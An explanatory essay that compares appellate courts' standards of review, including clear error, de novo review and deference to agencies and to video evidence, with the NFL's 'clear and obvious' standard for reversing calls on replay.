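The substantial-evidence standard for agencies is supposed to be slightly more deferential than clear error. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court chose the agency standard over clear error for reviewing the US patent office, but it found no other case in which a court had conceded that the choice would change the result. This fits Posner's view that judges distinguish only between deferring and not deferring.

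### Why questions of law get no deference

The cost of reversing explains much of this pattern, because it justifies less deference when more depends on the right answer. A mistaken finding about who was driving a car harms the parties to one case. A mistaken reading of a statute can harm everyone whose case it later governs, while reversing it may cost about the same. If that cost puts the threshold for a finding of fact at 70 percent, the earlier formula gives 52 percent for a legal ruling that would settle ten such cases, which is almost de novo review. (Overturning an old precedent is another matter, because many people may have relied on it.)

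Appeal courts are also well equipped to answer legal questions. Three judges hear most federal appeals. They receive written arguments on a few selected issues and have no trial to run. If each judge independently got a legal question right 70 percent of the time, a majority of the three would be right 78 percent of the time. The real gain is smaller because the judges read the same arguments and talk to each other. But the trial judge has no comparable advantage on legal questions, since watching the witnesses doesn't help with interpreting a statute.

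Many disputes mix law and fact. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018, text on FindLaw), a bankrupt company needed a creditor who was not an "insider" to consent to its reorganization plan. The company's owner held a $2.76 million claim against it but was plainly an insider. A member of the owner's board then sold the claim for $5,000 to a retired surgeon she was romantically involved with, and he consented. U.S. Bank, the company's largest creditor, argued that he was an insider too.

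Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court broke the dispute into three parts. What makes someone an insider is a question of law, so the bankruptcy judge gets no deference on it. What the surgeon and the board member did, and why, are questions of fact. The parties disagreed about how to review the last part, whether those facts amounted to a deal "at arm's length", as if between strangers. Kagan's test was whether answering such a question involves mainly legal or mainly factual work. If the work is developing legal principles "of use in other cases", a phrase the law firm Patterson Belknap quotes from the opinion, appeal courts should decide afresh. If it is sifting the details of one case, they should review only for clear error, with a "serious thumb on the scale" for the first court, as quoted in the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides US Bank NA v. Village at Lakeridge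 LLC*. Courts had applied the arm's-length idea for years without needing to elaborate on it, so the bankruptcy judge's finding stood.

The amount of deference therefore depends on how a court words the legal test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for four of the nine justices, pointed out that a different test for insiders might have involved more legal work and led to a different standard of review. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw some room for doubt about the bankruptcy judge's conclusion, because other buyers might have paid more for the claim if anyone had offered it to them.

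### Five reasons to defer on facts

The most familiar reason is that the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. A transcript leaves out their manner and tone of voice, so the trial judge has evidence that the appeal judges lack. The weight of this extra evidence depends on how much a witness's manner reveals. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the results of 206 papers and found that people could tell truth from lies 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If an impression that weak were the trial judge's only advantage, appeal judges would need to be only a little over 54 percent sure, from the rest of the record, that the finding was wrong before reversing it.

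Trial judges may do better than the people in these experiments, because they hear long testimony and cross-examination. Still, courts protect findings about credibility more than any other findings of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Anderson* that when a trial judge believes one of two witnesses who both told coherent, plausible stories that no other evidence contradicts, the finding "can virtually never be clear error".

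Trial judges also decide facts regularly. The Court reasoned in *Anderson* that this experience brings expertise, which would give their findings evidential weight even in cases decided on documents. But practice improves judgment mainly when people find out whether their earlier judgments were right, and trial judges seldom learn which witness was lying. Bond and DePaulo found that professionals, including police officers and judges, were no better than others at detecting lies. Experience may help more with other tasks, such as reconstructing a sequence of events from hundreds of exhibits. However, three appeal judges read the record instead of one, and the advantage a panel's numbers give it on questions of law applies to facts too.

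A third argument concerns the time and effort a second review takes. The Court in *Anderson* expected that repeating the trial judge's work would improve accuracy "only negligibly" while taking up a great deal of judges' time. It also thought that parties who had put their energy into persuading one judge should not have to persuade three more. Both points favor keeping a finding whether or not it is correct, so they are reasons for entrenchment.

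Deferring may save less work than this suggests. Appeal judges are supposed to consider all the evidence before deciding whether a finding is clearly wrong. If they do that and conclude that it is probably wrong, they have already done the work, and upholding it saves effort only by avoiding a retrial or discouraging other appeals. Deference would save more if judges read the record less carefully because they expected to affirm, but then they would also miss some clear mistakes. In a separate opinion in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the appeal court had gone wrong but worried that overburdened courts might conclude they should avoid a thorough review of the record.

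A separate reason to defer is finality, the value of ending a dispute. Owen and Mather (2000), in *Thawing Out the "Cold Record"*, observe that two fact-finders given the same case may reach different verdicts, and that repeatedly confronting people with this would erode their faith in the courts. The practical solution is to give each case the full attention of one fact-finder. They cite research suggesting that people in civil cases will accept even an unfavorable result if they feel they had some part in the process. They state explicitly that finality has nothing to do with whether the result is correct, so deferring for the sake of finality is also entrenchment.

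Finality cannot fully explain why appeal courts defer, because they reconsider rulings on points of law from scratch, even though the people who won those rulings also want their disputes to end. Finality is also a weak reason to leave an irreversible mistake in place. Owen and Mather therefore favor closer review in death-penalty cases.

Closer review doesn't always help the prisoner, though. In *Amadeo v. Zant* (1988), a trial court excused a death row prisoner's late challenge to his jury because it found that officials had concealed a memorandum about jury selection. The appeal court rejected that finding. The U.S. Supreme Court deferred to the trial court and reinstated the finding because the evidence supported both views, which allowed the prisoner to continue his challenge.

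The remaining reason is that the law assigns fact-finding to the trial court. Oldfather and Fernholz describe standards of review as rules that allocate power between trial and appeal courts. Before 1985, some federal appeal courts did not defer on findings that rested only on documents, because they could read the documents as well as the trial judge could. The committee responsible for the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure acknowledged that argument but rejected it, giving more weight to stability and economy. It warned that closer review would undermine the legitimacy of trial courts and "needlessly reallocate judicial authority".

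*Anderson* contains a purer example of protection by authority. The trial judge announced who had won, then asked the winner's lawyer to draft detailed findings. The Supreme Court was satisfied that the judge had reached his own conclusions. But it added that findings copied word for word from a lawyer's draft are still the court's, and an appeal court may reverse them only for clear error. A draft by the winner's lawyer is poor evidence of what happened, so its weight as evidence can't justify protecting its details as strongly as a judge's own findings.

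An argument for deferring to a trial court's authority has to explain why the trial court has that authority. For juries, the explanation is the Seventh Amendment, which limits when federal courts can re-examine facts that a jury has decided in a civil case. The Constitution gives no similar protection to facts decided by a trial judge. Federal trial and appeal judges are all nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, so neither group has a better democratic claim to decide the facts.

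### Deference to agencies on questions of law

Government agencies interpret the statutes they administer, and for forty years courts deferred to them on questions of law more than appeal courts ever deferred to trial judges. The Supreme Court began with a modest form of deference, adopted a much stronger one, and then abandoned the stronger form.

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant claimed overtime for nights spent on call in case of fire. The official who enforced the federal wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Court held that these views did not bind judges but could guide them. Their weight depended on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was, whether his position had been consistent, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade".

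Deference under *Skidmore* resembles evidential weight. A careful and consistent agency opinion is more likely to be right than one adopted last week for a lawsuit, and a judge who has weighed the agency's opinion and still thinks it wrong can reject it. The resemblance is imperfect because *Skidmore* puts much of the emphasis on reasons that judges can assess for themselves. Once judges fully understand an argument, the fact that an agency made it may add little. But an opinion from an agency with a good record can be useful evidence even if the agency explains it badly.

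*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) established the stronger form of deference. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could therefore add a polluting unit without a special permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court told judges to ask whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even one they would not have adopted themselves.

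One reason the Court gave for deferring was agencies' expertise, which is a matter of evidence. But its main theory was that Congress, by leaving a gap in the statute, had given the choice to the agency, whose leaders answer to an elected president. The case passes Strauss's test for this kind of authority. The Court deferred even though the agency had recently reversed its position, which would have counted against it under *Skidmore*. In a later case, *Brand X* (2005), the Court allowed an agency to depart from an appeal court's earlier reading of a statute unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

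In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to use independent judgment about what a statute means, and that ambiguity alone does not show that Congress wanted an agency to decide. Kagan argued in dissent that Congress often would want the agency to decide. For example, she thought Congress would rather have the Food and Drug Administration than a court decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein".

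*Loper Bright* ended the presumption that an unclear statute transfers authority to the agency. It left *Skidmore* in place, so judges can still treat an agency's opinion as evidence. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term, and judges must then respect the agency's choice if it stays within the limits Congress set.

### When appeal judges can watch the video

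If appeal courts defer because trial judges saw things that a transcript leaves out, they should defer less when the evidence is a recording they can watch themselves. Such evidence is now common. Sabatino (2025), in *Challenges in Appellate Review of Video- and Audio-Recorded Trial Evidence*, counted 140 US court decisions that mentioned "video evidence" in 2009 and 1,237 in 2023.

The best-known case is *Scott v. Harris* (2007). A police officer ended a high-speed chase by ramming the fleeing car, and the driver, who was left paralyzed, sued. Two lower courts considered the police video and decided that a jury should hear the case. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Justice Antonin Scalia saw a frightening "Hollywood-style car chase" that put bystanders at great risk, while Justice John Paul Stevens saw, in the same video, a driver who used his turn signal and waited for oncoming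 cars to pass.

Dan Kahan and two colleagues later showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the majority of the justices, but opinions differed along cultural and ideological lines. Watching a recording can therefore make a reviewer very sure of an interpretation that other reasonable people don't share.

The lower courts in *Scott* had decided only that the case needed a trial, and appeal courts always review that kind of decision de novo, so *Scott* did not itself abolish deference to trial judges' findings. In *Snap Judgment*, Barry (2015) traces the habit of judges examining recordings for themselves at this stage to a 1946 copyright case in which appeal judges listened to Cole Porter's songs. She questions whether they should keep doing so without limit, since understanding a video may take as much context as judging a witness's manner.

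Many states still defer to the facts found by a trial judge or jury but make an exception for the clearest recordings. In *Love v. State* (2017), the Indiana Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer as usual unless a video "indisputably contradicts" the findings. North Dakota's supreme court adopted the same test in 2021 and reversed a finding that a driver's license plate light had been out, because the video showed that it was on. The standard resembles American football's standard for replay. Sabatino, an appeal judge, would also ask whether the mistake affected the legal issue. If a trial court found that an officer hadn't drawn her gun as she approached a car, but a video showed that she had, the mistake could matter a great deal to whether the driver freely agreed to a search, but it would hardly matter to whether she had grounds to stop the car.

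In 2012 New Jersey's supreme court held that there was "little, if anything, to be gained" from deferring to a trial judge who had only watched a recorded police interrogation. The court overruled that decision in 2017, citing trial judges' experience and the legitimacy of trial courts. It also objected that under de novo review the highest court's findings prevail "not because they are necessarily superior but because they are last". A similar objection applies to deference, which can let the trial court's findings prevail merely because they came first.

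Magnuson and Thumma, a former chief justice of Minnesota and an Arizona appeal judge, want to keep the traditional standards of review for all recordings. They give thirteen reasons, several of which concern problems that a special rule for video would cause. Under such a rule, an appeal court would review a witness's testimony afresh if a lawyer played a recording of it at trial, but would defer if the lawyer read the same testimony aloud. Lawyers might choose the format with an appeal in mind. And since most trials combine live and recorded evidence, appeal courts would struggle to say which part of a judge's conclusion deserved deference. These are good reasons to have one standard for all evidence, but they don't show that it should be deferential. For that, Magnuson and Thumma rely largely on expertise, efficiency, stability and the proper division of authority.

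They also doubt that courts elsewhere disagree with New Jersey. The Colorado decision cited for de novo review concerned undisputed facts, and in the South Dakota decision the trial judge had made no findings about what happened. But Tennessee's supreme court does seem to disagree. It held in 2000 that when a trial judge makes findings at a hearing on whether to exclude evidence, appeal courts should not presume those findings are correct if they do not depend on anyone's credibility.

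On the other side, Owen and Mather argue that because of video, appeal courts can no longer claim they have no choice but to defer. Even so, they would keep deference in most routine civil appeals. They object mainly to courts that still cite necessity when their real reasons are finality and economy, and they want those courts to "come clean". Both sides accept that institutional reasons can justify deference where the trial judge had no better view.

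Even when appeal judges can watch a recording, the trial judge may have had more to go on. The trial judge may have heard witnesses explain what happened before the camera started recording. A recording of the trial itself may show only part of the courtroom. Owen and Mather describe a case in Washington State in which the appeal judges could not make out a prospective juror's alleged smirk on the video, so they deferred to the trial judge, who had been in a better position to see it. But if a recording captures everything relevant and the trial judge had no other evidence, having seen the witnesses is no longer a reason to defer to the trial judge. Courts that still defer in those cases must be relying on one of the institutional reasons.

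### Whether the standards change results

Kentucky provides a rough test of what happens when reviewers can see more of a trial. It allowed video recordings to replace written transcripts on appeal. According to a 1992 article cited by Owen and Mather, appeal courts reversed those cases no more often than others, and perhaps less often. One judge thought the recordings tended to reinforce the trial judge's decision. Reversal rates alone don't show whether the recordings persuaded appeal judges that trial judges were usually right, or whether appeal judges made little use of them.

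Studies of how courts review agencies' interpretations of statutes find that agencies win much more often under some standards than others. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker examined federal appeal decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*. Agencies won 77 percent of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56 percent when it applied *Skidmore*, and 39 percent under de novo review. The standards probably cause some of this gap. But judges often had some choice over which standard to apply, and those who already agreed with the agency may have found it easier to invoke *Chevron*.

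Comparing different kinds of cases can wrongly suggest that courts overturn more decisions when they defer. Paul Verkuil reported in 2002 that courts sided against the government in about half of disability-benefit cases, where the standard is deferential, but in only about a tenth of freedom-of-information cases, which they are supposed to decide de novo. Probably the first decisions differed in quality, or the courts did not apply the standards as written.

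The standard of review also affects who appeals, so a more deferential standard can leave the overturn rate unchanged even when courts correct far fewer mistakes. Suppose that trial judges make 100 mistaken findings, 30 obvious and 70 debatable, and that appeal courts recognize every mistake. Under de novo review, all 100 wronged parties appeal, along with 200 people whose cases the judges decided correctly, and the courts reverse 100 of 300 decisions. Under clear-error review, only the 30 parties wronged by obvious mistakes appeal, along with 60 people with correctly decided cases, and the courts reverse 30 of 90. The overturn rate is 33 percent under both standards, but the share of mistakes corrected falls from 100 percent to 30. This drop would not appear in overturn statistics, because they leave out mistakes that nobody appealed.

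## American football: requiring clear evidence before a call is reversed

In the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football, a replay reviewer may reverse an official's call only on "clear and obvious" evidence, even though the reviewer usually has the better view. The official sees a play once, at full speed and from one spot on the field, while the reviewer can watch it in slow motion from several angles. Appeal courts, by contrast, can justify deferring to the trial judge on the ground that only the judge saw the witnesses.

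Oldfather and Fernholz describe a 1989 game in which the Green Bay Packers trailed the Chicago Bears by six points with 32 seconds left. The Packers threw a touchdown pass, but an official ruled that the quarterback had illegally thrown it from beyond the line where the play began. The replay official watched the play several times, saw that the quarterback's foot had not crossed the line, and reversed the call after four minutes. The Packers won 14–13. The reversal was correct, but Ron Rivera of the Bears complained that the league "might as well just put robots in the football game".

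### How replay developed

The NFL's head of officiating, Art McNally, first timed video reviews with a stopwatch in 1976. According to the NFL's *History of Instant Replay*, trials in 1978 often left calls unresolved even after long reviews, and one supervisor thought the league would need at least 12 cameras at each game. The club owners adopted replay in 1986, approving it one season at a time. A replay official sat in a booth with two nine-inch monitors and two videocassette recorders and chose which plays to review. The official could reverse a call only on "indisputable visual evidence".

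From 1986 to 1991, replay officials reviewed 2,967 plays and reversed 376 calls, or 13 percent. Critics complained about the delays and about mistakes in the reviews themselves. The league concluded that nine of the 90 reversals in 1991 were wrong. In March 1992, 17 of the 28 clubs voted to keep replay, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, but eight clubs were enough to block it and 11 voted against. (The league's own history says that 17 voted against.)

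Replay returned in 1999, after a season of embarrassing mistakes. In one, officials credited the New York Jets with a touchdown that their quarterback had not scored, and the Seattle Seahawks missed the playoffs. Under the new rules, each coach could challenge two calls a game. If a challenged call stood, the team lost a timeout, one of the few breaks it could take. In the last two minutes of each half, an official in the booth started the reviews instead. The referee, who leads the officials on the field, watched the video and made the decision.

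The league has since changed most of the review process but kept the same standard of evidence. It began reviewing all scoring plays automatically in 2011 and later added turnovers, in which the ball passes to the other team. Since 2017, senior staff at the league's New York office have made the final decision, so the referee no longer decides whether to reverse his own crew's calls. Since 2024, coaches have needed to win only one challenge to get a third.

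By 2017 the league had also replaced "indisputable" with "clear and obvious". The two phrases could mean different things, since evidence can be clear and still leave room for dispute. But a league spokesman denied that the standard had changed, according to the NBC Sports article *NFL: There's been no change to the replay standard*. Soccer uses similar words, allowing video officials to correct a "clear and obvious error".

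The newest form of review, *replay assist*, began in 2021. Replay officials in the stadium or staff in New York tell the officials on the field about a mistake without holding a full review. The NFL's *Replay Assistance Rule* lists the questions they may help with, such as whether a player caught a pass or where the ball should be. They generally have to act before the clock for the next play reaches 20 seconds. In 2025 the league added several fouls to the list, including tripping and grabbing a face mask, but replay assist can only cancel penalties for these fouls, not add ones the officials missed.

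Replay assist also requires clear and obvious evidence, although it makes corrections much easier. Under the earlier formula, the threshold would be lower when a call is easier to reverse. A high threshold still makes sense here because the staff have only seconds to look, and a coach can challenge many of the calls they leave alone. A strict standard is harder to justify in a full review, which is usually the last chance to correct the call.

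### The argument for de novo review

In December 2009, Joseph Blocher, a law professor at Duke University, asked on a legal blog why replay officials did not review calls de novo (without deferring to the original call). Mitchell Berman, another law professor, discussed the question in Slate that month.

Berman starts from the purpose of replay, which is to get calls right. If every mistake is equally bad, a reviewer should choose whichever call is more likely to be correct, because that leads to the fewest mistakes. Criminal courts demand more certainty before they convict because they consider it much worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. To demand clear evidence for a similar reason, a football league would have to think it better to let ten wrong calls stand than to reverse one correct call, and Berman considers that idea silly.

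The earlier formula shows roughly how much worse the league would have to consider a wrong reversal than a wrongly upheld call. If reversing a correct call is ten times as bad as upholding a wrong one, the reviewer should be 91 percent sure before reversing. If "indisputable" means 95 percent sure, a wrong reversal would have to be 19 times as bad to justify the standard. The required certainty may be even higher than 95 percent, because "indisputable" sounds stricter than "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. *Standards of Review in Law and Sports* (Calandrillo and Davison, 2017) cites an American judge who asked his colleagues how sure a jury must be to convict, and their answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent.

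Berman then argues that the courts' reasons for deferring don't apply to football. Reviewers mostly deal with questions that have a right answer, such as whether a foot touched a line, so there is little discretion to respect. The league has largely kept judgment calls out of review, although it allowed review of pass interference in 2019. The reviewer also usually has better access to the facts than the official on the field.

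Calandrillo and Davison reach the same conclusion, stressing that a reviewer needs extremely strong evidence to reverse a call but none to uphold it. In the Super Bowl that ended the 2015 season, officials ruled that a Carolina player had not caught a pass, and the call stood after review. Both television announcers and the broadcaster's officiating expert thought he had caught it. Denver forced a fumble two plays later and went on to win.

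Oldfather and Fernholz are more sympathetic to the comparison with appeal courts, but they identify three differences: the setting of the review, the questions it covers, and appeal courts' power to make law. This power gives courts one of their best reasons for de novo review, which football lacks because a ruling about one player's foot settles only one play. Football also lacks the courts' best reason to defer.

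Reversing a decision is less disruptive in football than in an appeal court, which may reverse a judgment years later and order a new trial. A replay reviewer rules before the next play, so nobody has to undo anything that followed.

One important exception arises when an official wrongly rules that a runner is down and blows the whistle, because the other players may stop. Under the replay rules, as the Raiders published them, a reviewer who finds that the runner had already fumbled can award the ball to the player who recovered it, but not any ground he gained afterward. Nobody can know how far he would have run if the others had kept playing.

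Berman and his allies go slightly too far if they mean that a reviewer should ignore the official's call altogether. Suppose the video makes a reviewer 60 percent sure that a runner stepped out of bounds. The official who ruled that he stayed in was standing beside him and is right about such plays 80 percent of the time. By the earlier formula, the call should stand.

A call's weight as evidence depends on where the official was standing. If the official's view was blocked, the call is barely better than a guess, so the reviewer should follow the video even if it is only slightly persuasive. Requiring clear and obvious evidence for every reversal protects that call as much as one made by an official with a clear view.

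### Delay

Supporters of the high standard argue that it keeps the game moving, because coaches have less reason to challenge a doubtful call if they know it will probably stand. Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports de novo review, accepted on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the standard discourages frivolous challenges. But he thought this was unlikely to explain the rule, because the league already limits how many challenges a coach can make. The New Republic's *Football, Instant Replay, and Arbitrariness* pointed out that college football had the same high standard even though officials started nearly all of its reviews, which further weakens the explanation.

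Dorf, in *The Evidentiary Threshold for Instant Replay Reversal is Too High*, adds that officials can't tell how strong the video evidence is until they watch it, so a strict standard hardly affects whether they look. It can even make a review longer. A reviewer who is 80 percent sure after ten seconds could stop under a more-likely-than-not rule, but the league's rule requires them to keep searching for an angle that removes the remaining doubt.

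These writers may underestimate how many more challenges de novo review would produce. In the first seven weeks of 2025, coaches made 60 challenges, a little over one for every two games, when the rules allowed at least four per game. A lower standard could therefore increase the number without any change to the limit. The extra delay would still be small. Reviews averaged 1 minute 25 seconds during those weeks, so twice as many challenges would have added less than a minute of review time to the average game.

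The league has also saved time in other ways, without changing the standard for reversing a call. TSN's *Why NFL replay reviews are succeeding at unprecedented rates* compares the 2025 average review time with 2 minutes 20 seconds over the same part of 2023. It describes more use of quick reviews, in which the league office decides without showing the referee the video. The NFL's *Inside Art McNally GameDay Central* gives an average of 1 minute 25 seconds for the 2024 season too, so most of the improvement had probably come by then.

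### Officials' authority

Another argument for requiring clear evidence is that frequent reversals would weaken respect for officials. Berman replies that viewers at home see the replay anyway, so upholding a call they can see is wrong does little for the official's reputation. He also thinks a standard so demanding that reviewers follow it only sometimes may cause more disrespect than the original mistake.

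A high standard can also give officials too much influence over plays they didn't see well. On a close play, the official has to make a call even if he is almost guessing, and that call stands if the video is inconclusive. A reviewer may therefore have to uphold opposite calls on two identical plays because the officials guessed differently.

The league could take advantage of the clear-evidence standard by telling officials which way to call close plays. A commentator for NBC Sports suspected that it was quietly encouraging them to call a catch whenever a play looked like one, knowing that reviewers would rarely find enough evidence to reverse the call. Even if he was wrong, the incentive exists, because when review protects the first decision, whoever influences that decision has most of the control over the result. If the league wants close plays to count as catches, it would be more honest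 to say so in the catch rule, which would bind both officials and reviewers.

### The harm of taking a call away

Josh Patashnik offers a better defense in The New Republic. Suppose the officials rule against your team, and a review leaves the call in place because the video is inconclusive. You may be annoyed, but you had already adjusted to the bad news. Now suppose the officials rule for your team, and the reviewer reverses the call on equally inconclusive evidence. Patashnik thinks most fans would find this much worse, because they had begun to treat the benefit as theirs and the reversal draws attention to how arbitrary the original call was.

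Berman now accepts part of this. In The Regulatory Review's interview *What Regulators Can Learn From Sports* (2026), he says that using video to review officials is "significantly more fraught" than using it to make the first call, partly because of the delay and the effect of reversals on the emotional experience of a game. Even correct reversals have these drawbacks, which are grounds for entrenchment under the earlier formula.

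The harm done by reversing calls would have to be very large to justify requiring near certainty. If a wrong reversal is twice as bad as wrongly upholding a call, the reviewer should be at least 67 percent sure the call was wrong before reversing it, up from 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad. If every reversal, even a correct one, also does a fifth as much harm as wrongly upholding a call, the threshold rises to 73 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold reaches 95 percent only when a correct reversal does 90 percent as much harm as leaving a wrong call in place, and replay would then have little benefit.

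The size of the effect also depends on how settled people think a call is. Fans know the league checks every touchdown, and many probably wait before they celebrate fully. Fans also have good reason to feel cheated when their team loses because of a call the reviewer thought was 80 percent likely to be wrong. Patashnik's argument supports caution when the video leaves the reviewer nearly undecided, but not when the reviewer is fairly sure.

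### Missing camera angles

The law professor Howard Wasserman answered Blocher by questioning whether video gives a better view than the officials have. Sometimes it doesn't, because a player's body may hide the ball or no camera may be level with the goal line.

A reviewer can take this into account without a special standard. Poor video should leave the reviewer unsure, and an unsure reviewer will usually uphold the call because the official's judgment is also evidence. A higher threshold helps only if reviewers are overconfident, for example because slow motion makes an ambiguous play look clear. The league can check for overconfidence by testing reviewers on plays that another camera angle later settled. If it finds any, it can correct the reviewers' estimates or require them to be more confident before reversing a call.

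Sometimes the reviewer doesn't have the right footage. Near the end of the 2015 college basketball final between Duke and Wisconsin, officials ruled that a Wisconsin player had touched the ball last before it went out of bounds. They reviewed the play, could not tell whether the call was right, and let it stand. Dorf says that television viewers saw an angle the officials never saw, and that it proved the call wrong. De novo review would not have helped much, because the officials had no evidence that favored either team.

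Under the same standard, NFL replay reviews can also correct fewer mistakes in less popular games. Sunday's early games usually have fewer broadcast cameras than evening games, so the same mistake is less likely to be obvious on video. In 2025 the league began using 12 fixed cameras along the boundaries of the field in every stadium. These help with plays at the sidelines and goal lines but may not show whether a receiver in the middle of the field held on to the ball.

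### What the reversal rate can show

The league's figures show a large rise in the share of reviewed calls that it reverses.

| Season | Plays reviewed | Reviews per game | Share reversed | Average review (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 195 | 0.8 | 29% | 2:54 |
| 2010 | 361 | 1.4 | 37% | 2:42 |
| 2013 | 423 | 1.7 | 44% | 2:25 |
| 2017 | 429 | 1.7 | 46% | 1:44 |
| 2020 | 364 | 1.4 | 54% | 2:26 |
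| 2022 | 283 | 1.0 | 58% | 2:25 |

The higher reversal rate does not by itself show that reviewers defer much less than they did in 1999. Berman warned against this kind of inference when the rate was lower. He notes that American prosecutors win about 90 percent of their cases, but few scholars conclude that juries ignore the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors mostly bring strong cases, and coaches likewise have every reason to save their challenges for calls they expect to be overturned.

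Better video can also raise the reversal rate even if the standard of evidence stays the same. The league introduced high-definition review in 2007, with pictures five times as sharp, so a mistake that looked only probable on the old monitors might have been obvious on the new ones.

The kinds of plays reviewed have also changed. The Pro Football Hall of Fame's *Inventor of Instant Replay's Legacy Lives on* (2015) reports that coaches' challenges made up 252 of the 361 reviews in 2010 but only 183 of 423 in 2013, after the league began checking every score. Replay assist then removed many plays from the count. Between 2020 and 2021, reversals fell from 198 to 158 and upheld calls from 166 to 121, although the league played 16 more games. Some of the drop in reversals probably came from staff correcting mistakes without a full review.

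The effect of selection shows more directly in 2025, when the league began giving coaches' assistants the same video feed that the replay official was watching. They had previously seen only the television broadcast, which often showed a useful angle too late. In the first seven weeks, 60 percent of challenges succeeded, compared with 40 percent the season before. One club employee told ESPN that the new view had stopped him from making a couple of challenges, as should happen if coaches can see that a call was right.

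With only 60 challenges, chance could easily move the success rate by ten points in either direction, so the true improvement may be smaller. But coaches also made more challenges than the average of 51.5 over the same weeks of the previous four seasons. If the success rates are about right, challenges corrected roughly 36 calls in those weeks, while the average number of challenges at the old rate would have corrected about 21. Better information for the people who ask for review may have led to more corrections than a modest change in the standard would have.

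### Do reviewers follow the standard?

People have doubted that reviewers follow the written standard for almost as long as it has existed. In *Blowing the Whistle on the NFL's New Instant Replay Rule*, an essay on the rules introduced in 1999, Guggenheim argued that the standard was unclear and that referees applied it inaccurately. Patashnik thought referees used a standard between de novo review and true indisputability. Berman agreed that they sometimes reversed calls on weaker evidence than the rule required, but found it hard to deny that they still demanded much more than evidence of a probable mistake.

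The 1991 figures allow a rough test of whether replay officials followed the standard. If reviewers reverse only when they are at least 95 percent sure, and their confidence is well calibrated, no more than about one reversal in 20 should be wrong. That would be four or five of the 90 reversals in 1991, but the league found that nine were wrong. Either the officials were reversing on weaker evidence or they were too sure of themselves. A low error rate would not prove that reviewers follow the standard, because most reversals may concern obvious mistakes, and these would hide a few that rested on weak evidence.

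Individual disputes are even harder to interpret. In 2017, the league's head of officiating, Alberto Riveron, overturned a touchdown catch by Zach Miller of the Chicago Bears because he believed the video showed the ball hitting the ground. The NBC Sports writer thought this was difficult to see at best. If the writer was right, Riveron may have reversed a call he considered only probably wrong, or he may have been certain but mistaken. These two errors need different remedies, but an observer cannot tell which one occurred.

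Two games in 2026 revived the complaint. One was a September overtime game between the Kansas City Chiefs and Indianapolis Colts. Florio (2026), in *Key overtime ruling in Colts-Chiefs ignored the "clear and obvious" standard*, argued that the Chiefs should have won after a fumble by the Colts' LaQuon Treadwell. The Chiefs still won, 33–30, with a field goal as time expired (The Canadian Press, *Mahomes and Walker shine, Butker hits winning 40-yarder as Chiefs beat Colts*, 2026).

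In November, the Las Vegas Raiders beat the Cleveland Browns 16–13, according to Sports Illustrated's *Raiders' Comeback Win* (2026). This time the dispute was over a fumble by the Raiders' quarterback, Fernando Mendoza. In *Replay review whiffed on key Fernando Mendoza fumble*, Florio (2026) described a growing problem with how the league applies its standard. Kasabian (2026) reported in *New NFL Rumors on Rule Changes for Replays After Controversies* that the league does not plan to change the system, despite several controversial calls in recent weeks.

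Such complaints are weak evidence that reviewers are drifting toward de novo review. Commentators write about the calls they disagree with, which are a tiny and unusual share of all reviews. A reviewer can also depart from the standard by deferring too much and upholding a call that was clearly wrong. A run of bad decisions in both directions would suggest that reviewers disagree about what counts as clear, or are not very good at reading the video, rather than that they are drifting.

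The league already collects useful information when a call survives review, because the referee announces whether the call is "confirmed", meaning the video showed it was right, or "stands". Berman quotes the referees' manual of the time, which reserved "stands" for cases without enough visual evidence to decide.

A ruling that the call "stands" can come from a reviewer who has no idea what happened or from one who is 85 percent sure that the official was wrong. Only the second reviewer is deferring to the official. If reviewers privately recorded how likely they thought it was that each call was wrong, the league could count the probable mistakes it left in place. It could also see whether some reviewers reverse a call when they are 70 percent sure it was wrong while others wait until they are 95 percent sure.

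### The five decisions the league wanted back

In February 2026, Troy Vincent, the league's head of football operations, said the league considered five of the 171 replay review or replay assist decisions in the 2025 season to be mistakes. That is an error rate of 2.9 percent (Kahler, 2026, *Payton, Vrabel express concern over replay errors in early games*).

It isn't clear what the 171 decisions were. TSN reported 137 reviews in the first seven weeks, and at that pace an 18-week season would have about 350. So 171 seems much too low to count all reviews, let alone all reviews and replay assists. It could be the number of reversals, since the league reversed 164 calls in 2022. It is also fairly close to the number of coaches' challenges expected at the pace of the first seven weeks, about 154, although Vincent did not describe it that way.

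The meaning of the error rate depends on the answer. If the 171 were all reversals, 2.9 percent of them were wrong, a large improvement on the 10 percent of 1991. But a count of reversals would leave out every wrong call that a reviewer upheld, the kind of mistake a deferential standard produces. Even if the 171 included some upheld calls, the league might not have regretted upholding a call that was probably wrong, because the reviewer had applied the standard correctly.

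Four of the five decisions came in games that started at 1 p.m. Vincent blamed the number of games at that hour. Sean Payton and Mike Vrabel, head coaches who serve on the committee that proposes rule changes, said the league's replay center may have had too few staff. John Lynch, a general manager on the same committee, pointed to the smaller number of cameras. The figure is poor evidence for any of these explanations, though all are plausible. As many as nine of the roughly 15 games in a week start at 1 p.m., so four of five mistakes would often fall at that hour by chance alone.

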